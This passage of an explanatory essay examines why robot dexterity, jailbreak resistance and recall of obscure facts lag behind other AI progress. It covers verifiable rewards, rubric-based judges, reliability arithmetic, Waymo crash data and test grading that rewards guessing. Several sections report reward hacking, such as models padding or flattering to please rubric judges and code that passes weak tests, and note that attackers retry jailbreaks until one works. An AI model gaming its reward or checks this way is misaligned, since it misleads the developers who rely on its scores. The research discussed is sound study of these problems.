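Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall a stored fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning let models answer simple questions that they almost never got right otherwise, even though the questions needed no working out. But a model that invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to give a false final answer. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), current models don't by default reason in the way that is most useful for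 recall, which suggests that developers have put less work into recall than into mathematics.

Some users don't need the model to remember facts, because it can look them up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. A basic search program that picked three paragraphs also helped at every level of rarity, though it found the right passage a little less often for rare facts. Lookup makes up for most of the shortage of training data on published facts, but it doesn't help a robot decide how hard to grip a wet glass.

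### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compared the data available for robots with the data behind models that handle text and images. The calculation has four steps:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model.
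2. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings that pair video with motor commands.
3. The first is about 100,000 times the second.
4. If developers keep adding about one year of data per year, robots will have as much as language models in 100,000 years.

Goldberg credits the conversion in the first step to a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and does not show the arithmetic. The conversion is easy to check for text alone. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, that is about 89,000 years of nonstop reading, so the first step is about right.

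The fourth step is the weakest because collection rates can change quickly. If the amount collected doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in 17 years. A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night could record that much in one year. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the people controlling those robots would cost about $17.5 billion, excluding the robots themselves. The biggest technology companies could afford that, but they would also have to find and train around 440,000 full-time operators. Goldberg made a safer claim in *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), a talk at MIT, which describes a 100,000-fold gap rather than a wait of 100,000 years.

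A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model. Policies that start from a model pretrained on images and text need robot data mainly to learn movement. But a thousand hours of folding the same towel probably teach less than a thousand hours of varied reading. The calculation shows that robot data are scarce compared with text, but not how much would be enough.

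### Can developers make the missing robot data?

Goldberg considers three ways to produce more data and finds a problem with each. Teleoperation gives exact recordings, but it is slow and requires a skilled operator. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is unreliable for handling objects because it models friction and soft materials only roughly. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

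Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would cover about a third of the gap even if every minute showed someone using their hands. The larger problem is that flat video doesn't record exact finger positions in three dimensions, and software can only estimate them roughly. Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to solve this soon. Each source of data is imperfect, but a mixture might still work. For example, a robot could learn the general course of a task from video and the fine movements from a smaller amount of teleoperation.

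Goldberg prefers a fourth source, recordings of robots working at narrow jobs. Conventional engineering would make the robots reliable enough to sell, and the recordings would then help them learn related jobs. He has a commercial interest in this approach because Ambi Robotics uses it. The company's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data.

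That is 22 times the size of the dataset in his own calculation, but it comes from machines that handle packages, so it does little to prepare a robot for loading a dishwasher. Robots also need variety in their tasks, objects and surroundings. Working robots can't yet supply much of that variety, because a company can only sell them for jobs they already do well.

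## The case that progress follows cheap checking

Developers need fewer recorded examples if a model can practise a task and a computer can check each attempt. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare the model's final number with the correct one, so nobody has to write out the solution. Programming and the ARC puzzles also allow this kind of check, and some researchers think that how quickly a domain progresses depends largely on how easily attempts can be checked.

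### Practice with an automatic marker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name. Its program gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method on a large scale, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics it had to put the final answer in a set format so that a program could find it and compare it with the key, and in programming a program ran the model's code on test cases. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

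A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's reward, and A is its advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

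DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to copy at this stage, but over 10,400 training steps its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The programs checked 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At one minute per answer, a person would have needed more than 40 working years to check them all.

DeepSeek chose simple rules over a neural network to mark these answers because, in long training runs, models learn to exploit a network's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Exact checks don't entirely prevent it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of code that passes a weak set of tests but is incorrect.

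### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The law has five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast checks: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
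3. Scalable checks: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The last condition is easy to meet, because the average of many pass-or-fail results is also a graded score.

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, about as much, or more. A Sudoku puzzle takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Developers can often make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance, so how easy a task is to check depends partly on how much of this preparation they have done.

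Wei's main historical evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without easy, reliable checks would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is also difficult to refute, because a supporter can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. Wei's account of the mechanism is more convincing. Quick and accurate checks let developers make many adjustments to a network, each based on good information. He also says digital progress has been faster than physical progress because iteration is faster.

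In *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) gives a similar account. He asks how far an AI system can practise a task. The system must be able to start new attempts, make many of them, and have each one scored automatically. Otherwise, progress depends on skills that carry over from other tasks or on what he calls weaker means, such as the imitation that many robots learn from.

### Grading single attempts

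Wei's conditions give these results for one attempt in each slow domain:

| Condition | Reply to a harmful request | Answer about an obscure fact | Robot folding a towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Mostly, with disputes over borderline requests | Yes | Mostly |
| Fast checks | Seconds, with a model as judge | Instant, with an answer key | Minutes, because the robot has to finish first |
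| Scalable checks | Yes | Yes | One attempt at a time per robot |
| Low noise | Partly, since judges may count useless answers as harmful | Yes, if the key is accurate | Depends on the cameras and sensors |
| Graded reward | Yes | Yes, by averaging | Yes, by stages of the task |

The robot clearly fails the conditions on speed and scale. The harmful request comes closer to meeting all five, though people disagree about what counts as harmful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that no fixed checking program can be perfectly accurate when people disagree about the right answer, and that their disagreement adds noise to the reward. A developer can reduce this problem by grading against a written policy. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, then trained a network on them to score new replies.

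That network can itself be vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on learned scores for safety and helpfulness could lead to hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. The model was therefore trained on safety with a noisier signal than on mathematics, and for less time.

Obscure facts meet every criterion in the table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists factual questions, checked by database lookup, alongside mathematics and code as suitable for verifiable rewards. A program can check an obscure birthday as easily as an arithmetic answer. The court decisions that ChatGPT invented in the Avianca case were easy to check against a legal database. If easy checking were enough for fast progress, developers should have fixed these errors early.

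### Checking one case and checking every case

A supporter of the verifier's law can reply that cheap grading of a single answer often leaves the developer's real goal unchecked. For jailbreaks, the developer wants a model to be safe whatever the user types. Let M(x) stand for the model's reply to an input x. A judge can check whether M(x) is safe for one particular x, but the goal is

M(x) is safe for every possible x

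Testing can disprove this claim with one unsafe reply but can't prove it with any practical number of safe ones. Further training also changes M, so the developer has to repeat the earlier tests. An attacker needs only one unsafe reply, so easy grading helps attackers at least as much as defenders.

The robustness of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 improved slowly, even though it is easy to check. A program can test almost instantly whether a network still gives an altered photograph the right label, and people usually agree on what that label should be.

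But no one has checked that a model can solve every mathematics problem either, and that did not slow progress in mathematics. People mostly judge models' mathematical ability by their average performance, which developers can estimate from a sample of problems. They can learn much less from a sample about the worst input. So the reply depends on two other explanations, that people judge jailbreak resistance by its rare failures and that attackers look for those failures.

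Obscure facts are difficult because learning one does not help a model learn the next. A developer would need an answer key with an entry for every fact, and could then train the model on the key directly.

Reinforcement learning also needs a right answer to reward. If a model gives the right date once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 answers has only about a 1.6% chance of including a right one (1 − 0.999^16). Without an answer key, the model can't reliably grade its own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how well language models solve problems with how well they check solutions. For some tasks, checking took essentially the same knowledge as solving, which supports an earlier finding that models can improve themselves at Sudoku but not at factual recall.

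This reply is only partly right, because Yang and colleagues found that practice in recalling some facts carries over to others. The reply holds for facts a model has never stored, where it is the same as the missing-data explanation. It is weaker for facts the model has stored but fails to recall. A habit of saying "I don't know" could also carry over between questions if developers reward it.

### What a robot attempt costs

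Slow progress in robot dexterity fits this view more easily. Suppose one attempt at folding a towel takes two minutes, including the time to crumple the towel again. One robot would need about 20 years without a break to make 5.3 million attempts, the number in DeepSeek's run, and 100 robots would need about two and a half months. A large company could afford 100 robots, but someone also has to reset the scene, replace broken objects and repair the robots' worn fingers.

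Variety is harder to provide for robots. Judging by the number of training steps and passes through the data, DeepSeek's run used about 200,000 different questions. A program can load a new question instantly, but giving a robot that much variety means finding new objects and arranging them in different rooms.

Developers avoid most of these problems by training robots in simulation, where a program can restart an attempt at once and read the exact position of every object. But as Goldberg noted, simulation works much better for walking than for handling objects. Walking robots also face slow trials in the real world, so slow trials alone can't explain why robots have progressed less at handling objects. Quick checks in simulation help only if the simulated task is close enough to the real one, and improving the simulator requires measurements of contact and friction, which are scarce.

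### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks have no exact check, and since 2025 developers have tried to create substitutes. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, which are checklists written for individual questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each question with the help of a reference answer. A second model then judged which items an answer met, and the reward was

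reward = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

An essential item had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. With one item of each kind, an answer that missed only the optional item would earn 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. An exact check is a rubric with one item. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of scores to be summed.

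On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations marked with rubrics that physicians wrote, this version did up to 31% better in relative terms than training with a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. A smaller comparison helps to explain the gain:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
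| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using only a reference answer or only a rubric produced about two-thirds of the full gain. However, in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the final test, so the model could have learned to write answers that score well with that judge in particular.

Some of the same researchers at the AI data company Scale AI later found that this was a serious problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models on the rubric items that the judge had just started to credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of these items that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

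The stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less correct, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is hard for a rubric to cover every way an answer might mislead, even if it lists the facts the answer should contain. Rewarding a model for adding claims seems unlikely to reduce hallucination, although the panel also consisted of language models, and the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the worse answers is only a correlation.

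Researchers are working on both problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a system for detecting flattery, self-praise and padding, which are harder to spot than cheating on an exact test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model can't earn a high score with a fixed template.

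Automated checking has improved for computer use. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a model-based judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. It almost never passes a failed attempt, while two earlier judges passed at least 22% and 45% of failed attempts. A reliable judge could help developers train models on long computer tasks, which few models complete.

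Rubrics and model judges narrow the gap between tasks with exact checks and tasks without them, but they help less with the three slow domains. A better judge can't show that no jailbreak exists, and scoring video of a robot doesn't make the robot fold faster. Direct questions about obscure facts were already easy to check.

### Attention, data and economic value

Karpathy later added to his account in an April 2026 talk, published as an edited transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). He attributed jaggedness to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He credits the improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pretraining, not to general progress. He also thinks developers can make almost any task verifiable to some extent, and suggests a panel of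 model judges for writing.

Karpathy posted an AI-written summary with the transcript, after reading it and finding no glaring mistakes. It contains a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The factors multiply, so a very low value for any one of them keeps the result low. But none of them has a unit, so a writer can explain almost any outcome afterwards by adjusting the four values. Two of the factors also overlap, since developers give more attention to tasks that make money.

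The ARC puzzles show why an explanation of progress should also consider how much attention a problem gets. A program could mark the puzzles exactly from the start, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply only when larger prizes were offered and a major developer worked on them. Writing poses the opposite problem for the verifier's law, because Morris and colleagues list it with coding as an area of rapid improvement even though no program can mark an essay exactly.

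Cheap checking therefore best explains how quickly a domain improves after developers turn to it. It explains much of the fast progress in mathematics and programming and some of the delay in robot dexterity. To explain slow progress on jailbreaks, we also need the facts that attackers adapt and that defenses are judged by their worst case. Cheap checking adds least to explaining errors on facts a model has never stored, because an answer key for checking them would also supply the missing data.

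## The case that success is judged by rare failures

A score of 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles left developers with little more to gain. A robot that put away glasses at the same success rate would fail with about one glass in 13, and few households would keep it. The three slow domains may therefore have improved about as fast as the others, while people held them to a much stricter standard.

### Small errors add up

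Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then p^n. For a task with 20 steps:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To finish 99% of 20-step tasks, a system can fail on only about one step in 2,000. The same arithmetic applies to facts. If a chatbot writes biographies containing 20 facts each and gets each fact right 99% of the time, 18% of the biographies will contain at least one error.

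The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A system will finish more tasks than the formula predicts if it notices and fixes its mistakes, or if its mistakes cluster in a few difficult tasks.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has data on how much shorter tasks must be for models to complete them more reliably. It reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on software and research tasks. METR (2026) got the same figure for that period after revising its tasks. The 80% horizon, for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, followed a similar trend but was about five times shorter.

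If models failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter. METR fits a different curve, in which each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, judging by the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the two assumptions give:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's curve |
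|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 36 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation, since METR's tests are not precise enough to measure a 99% horizon. But the trend in the 80% horizon suggests that a stricter standard mostly delays usefulness without slowing progress. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the seven-month pace. On METR's curve, the delay for 99% would be about four and a half years.

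### Proving that failures are rare

A very reliable system is also hard to test. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tries therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. One failure along the way raises the total to about 47,000.

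A robot that takes two minutes to fold a towel would need about six weeks of nonstop work to make 30,000 attempts. Most benchmarks are far too small for this purpose. A perfect score on the 108 chores in OSWorld2.0 would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.8%. And if 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98%. The rule also requires trials that resemble real use, so it doesn't cover attackers who deliberately search for failures.

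Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars were safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

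### From a perfect ride to a taxi service

Self-driving cars are the best-documented example of a long wait between a working demonstration and a reliable product. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in one of the project's cars in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had thought the technology was very close.

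Company forecasts were also too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In October 2026 Tesla began running its robotaxis in Austin until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Musk said the company was still trying to make sure the cars didn't run over pets that are hard to see at night.

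Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In February 2023, it announced its first million miles with no human driver (Waymo, 2023). Waymo reports that the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's cars completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, although they now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

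Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These are Waymo's own calculations. The human figures leave out freeways, and the figure for all injuries includes an estimate of how many crashes people never report. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result in an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76%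 lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

Deaths are still too rare for a confident comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo has only just driven about as far as a fleet with no deaths would need to for such a comparison. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo's cars, though none of the cars appeared to be at fault. Experts also told the newspaper that the current data reflect limited operating conditions. Waymo's cities have little snow, for example.

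The public service in Phoenix began about six years after Karpathy's perfect ride. One good ride is almost no evidence about failures that happen once in thousands of rides, so the delay fits the rare-failure explanation. But Patel suggested that much of the time may instead have gone into basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from general-purpose models. If so, developers starting today would need less time. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because these models still have many gaps.

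### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. His rule of thumb is that each nine takes the same amount of work.

If developers work at a steady pace, each nine also takes the same time, T. The failure rate then falls tenfold every T, so it has a constant half-life of about 0.3 × T. A long march of nines therefore doesn't require slow progress. Going from 10% failures to 0.01% takes three nines, or about ten halvings. That would take a little over three years at the 3.8-month half-life of ARC-AGI-2, and five years at the six-month half-life of short computer chores.

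Karpathy guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability during his five years there. That implies the failure rate halved every six to nine months, close to the figure for computer chores. He gave no measurements, and the rule that each nine takes equal work is only his impression.

METR's comparison of time horizons across domains gives a slower figure for Tesla. For most domains, METR used published benchmark scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. For driving, it instead counted an hour as a success if the driver never had to take over, and used reports from drivers and tracking apps to find the average time between takeovers. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is that average multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69.

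| Domain, as of early 2025 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use from the screen or web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's software | Measured by time between takeovers | About 20 months |

METR applied the same 50% threshold to driving as to software, and driving still improved at least three times more slowly. This is evidence that a strict standard isn't the only reason a domain looks slow. A low starting point doesn't explain the difference either, because computer use had a far shorter time horizon than software but improved at a similar rate.

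The driving data are weak, though. Drivers may have used Tesla's software mainly on roads where they expected it to work, and cautious drivers may have taken over when the car would have coped. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not get the data to measure it. METR adds that benchmarks for the other domains are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to improve on them with reinforcement learning. Driving may be slower because it is more expensive to test, as the verifier's law would predict.

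Some failures in the slow domains are also too common to be explained this way. Neither the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier nor the models in the laundry test would meet even a 90% standard.

### Why unreliable coding agents are useful

Coding agents, models that write and run programs with little supervision, became useful long before they were reliable. This seems to contradict the rare-failure view, but a programmer can usually run the code, reject it if it fails and ask for another version. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the programmer recognises every failure, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

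1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Retries help even more within a long task. If a system that gets 99% of steps right can notice each failure and retry that step once, its success rate per step rises to 99.99%. It then finishes 99.8% of 20-step tasks, compared with 82% without retries.

Retrying doesn't remove failures that the review misses. If the programmer misses one failure in ten, then of every 100 attempts by the 70% agent, the programmer accepts 70 good ones and 3 bad ones, so about 4% of the accepted code is faulty however many times the agent tries. A retry also can't undo harm that has already happened. Karpathy makes this point about code that handles personal data, where one mistake could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He thinks such software needs a march of nines too, unlike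 a casual project.

Retrying is therefore practical only when someone notices the failure before it does damage and can easily try again. Self-driving cars can't undo a crash, but they can sometimes stop or get help from a person. Karpathy suspects that remote staff help more than passengers realise, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

With jailbreaks, retries help the attacker, who loses only one message to each refusal. The developer's closest equivalent to a programmer's review is a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Retries do help with the opposite mistake, refusing a harmless request, because the user can reword it.

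Users can easily ask a model again about an obscure fact, but they often can't tell which answer is right. A retry helps only if they have some way to check, as the lawyers in the Avianca case did. Someone who asks about a little-known person may have no source to check against, or may find a source that gives the answer and no longer need the model. Someone who doesn't suspect an error won't check at all.

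Whether a robot can recover from a failure depends on the object. If it drops a towel while folding it, it can pick the towel up and start again, mainly losing a few minutes, provided its cameras show the mistake. It can't retry with a broken glass or a spilled pan of hot oil. A company that wants to sell robots before they are very reliable can choose jobs where most mistakes can be fixed by trying again, or keep a remote operator ready to take over. The operator's wages then become part of the cost of each failure.

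## The case that effort went to other goals

Developers may have put most of their money and time into other goals. This is a simpler explanation than the earlier ones, which assume that developers tried hard to close these gaps and met some obstacle. Investors have given robotics companies tens of billions of dollars, but a company can spend its share on drones or delivery carts without improving how a robot hand grips a plate. Developers also test chatbots in ways that reward guessing, so some hallucinations may come from efforts to raise test scores.

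### What the robotics money paid for

F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), an annual review by a venture capital firm, puts investment in robotics at a record $20.4 billion in 2025. Most of that money had little to do with household chores. In an earlier F-Prime estimate for the same year, reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025), defence made up 63% of a projected $21 billion. The defence deals included the $4.1 billion acquisition of Blue Halo, which paid the company's previous owners rather than engineers. General-purpose robotics, which includes humanoids and AI-driven machines, received about $5 billion, up from $2 billion in 2024.

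Humanoid companies alone received about $3 billion in 2025 and $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. One of them, Figure, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025. Only part of this money went to hands, because these companies also pay for motors, batteries, factories and research on walking. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025* covers more than 17,500 companies, but it groups them by market, such as logistics or healthcare. These groups can't isolate funding for dexterity, since companies in different markets may work on grasping.

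Funding seems to have grown quickly since then. Prosus Ventures (2026), an investment firm openly optimistic about robotics, counts $55 billion of venture funding by August 2026 and expects $89 billion by the end of the year. Comparing these figures with F-Prime's 2025 total would not give a reliable growth rate, because the two firms may count different companies and deals.

In 2024, humanoid companies raised more than a thousand times the $1.1 million that the ARC contest offered that year. But developers working on the ARC puzzles could build on existing language models, which help robot developers less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics as only weakly tied to progress in the leading models. Robotics labs use small models that handle images and text, which are already good enough to interpret commands,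 but they mostly try to scale up their own models on their own data.

### Robot models use little computing power

Epoch AI estimated the training computation of 26 models tested on real manipulation tasks. As of August 2025, the largest used about 1% as much as the leading models in other areas of AI, even counting the training of any image-and-text model it was built on. The largest training effort specific to robotics, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations, compared with an estimated 5 × 10^26 for the language model Grok 4. Most leading robot models are also small, with between 5 and 14 billion weights, while the largest language models have trillions, according to SemiAnalysis' *Where does a robot think*.

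Epoch AI thinks this wide gap in computation is due to scarce robot data and limited hardware rather than neglect. Many of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also train far larger language models, so these companies could use more of their chips on robots. But a developer with a few years' worth of movement recordings would gain little by training on them with a hundred times more computation.

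This interpretation is based partly on correspondence with robotics experts, and Epoch AI left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their computation well enough. Still, this interpretation counts against the view that robot hands lag because nobody chose to invest in them.

Training computation is also an incomplete measure of effort. Epoch AI found that at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used less than half of the computing power spent on research and development. In robotics, much of the work doesn't involve computing, because companies pay people to operate robots and record the results.

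### Effort on safeguards and factual accuracy

Venture funding can't show how much developers spend on resisting jailbreaks or getting facts right. The same companies do both kinds of work on the same general models, and one training run may reward safety, helpfulness and accuracy together. Any dollar figure for either would depend on how a company divided the shared costs.

Published training methods partly show how much effort developers put into safety. DeepSeek, for example, built a large set of labelled safety examples for DeepSeek-R1 but used the resulting scores only late in training. This took effort, though much less than DeepSeek put into mathematics. We can infer little from this about companies that also build filters and monitor accounts. Developers also have a reason not to use the strictest safeguards, because a filter that blocks more attackers usually blocks more honest users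 too.

On factual accuracy, Kalai and colleagues describe "extensive work on the problem" and list several training methods that reduced false answers, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". They argue that work on reducing hallucination competes with a much larger effort to do well on tests that reward guessing. Theirs is the most developed version of the argument that effort went elsewhere, and the only one with a mathematical derivation.

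### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing optimal

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

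If a model guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it knows nothing about, it will get about three right by luck. Under right-or-wrong grading, it earns a point for each of those and loses none for the rest, which are all wrong.

The same grading can rank a less trustworthy model first. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70 to the first model's 60 despite giving 30 wrong answers. IBM describes a real case from OpenAI's research in which o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small GPT-5 model on a test of short factual questions, but guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

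### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0

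The qt terms cancel, leaving q > t. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. The penalty rises steeply for higher thresholds:

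| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

At t = 0.75, the ranking of the two models in the earlier example reverses. The cautious one still scores 60 points, while the one that guesses scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

Some school exams have long taken marks off for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in the instructions, since a model would otherwise have no information about how much caution the test rewards. They also want the penalty added to established tests. They think adding another hallucination test would do less, because developers would still focus more on the old ones.

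### An audit of ten evaluations

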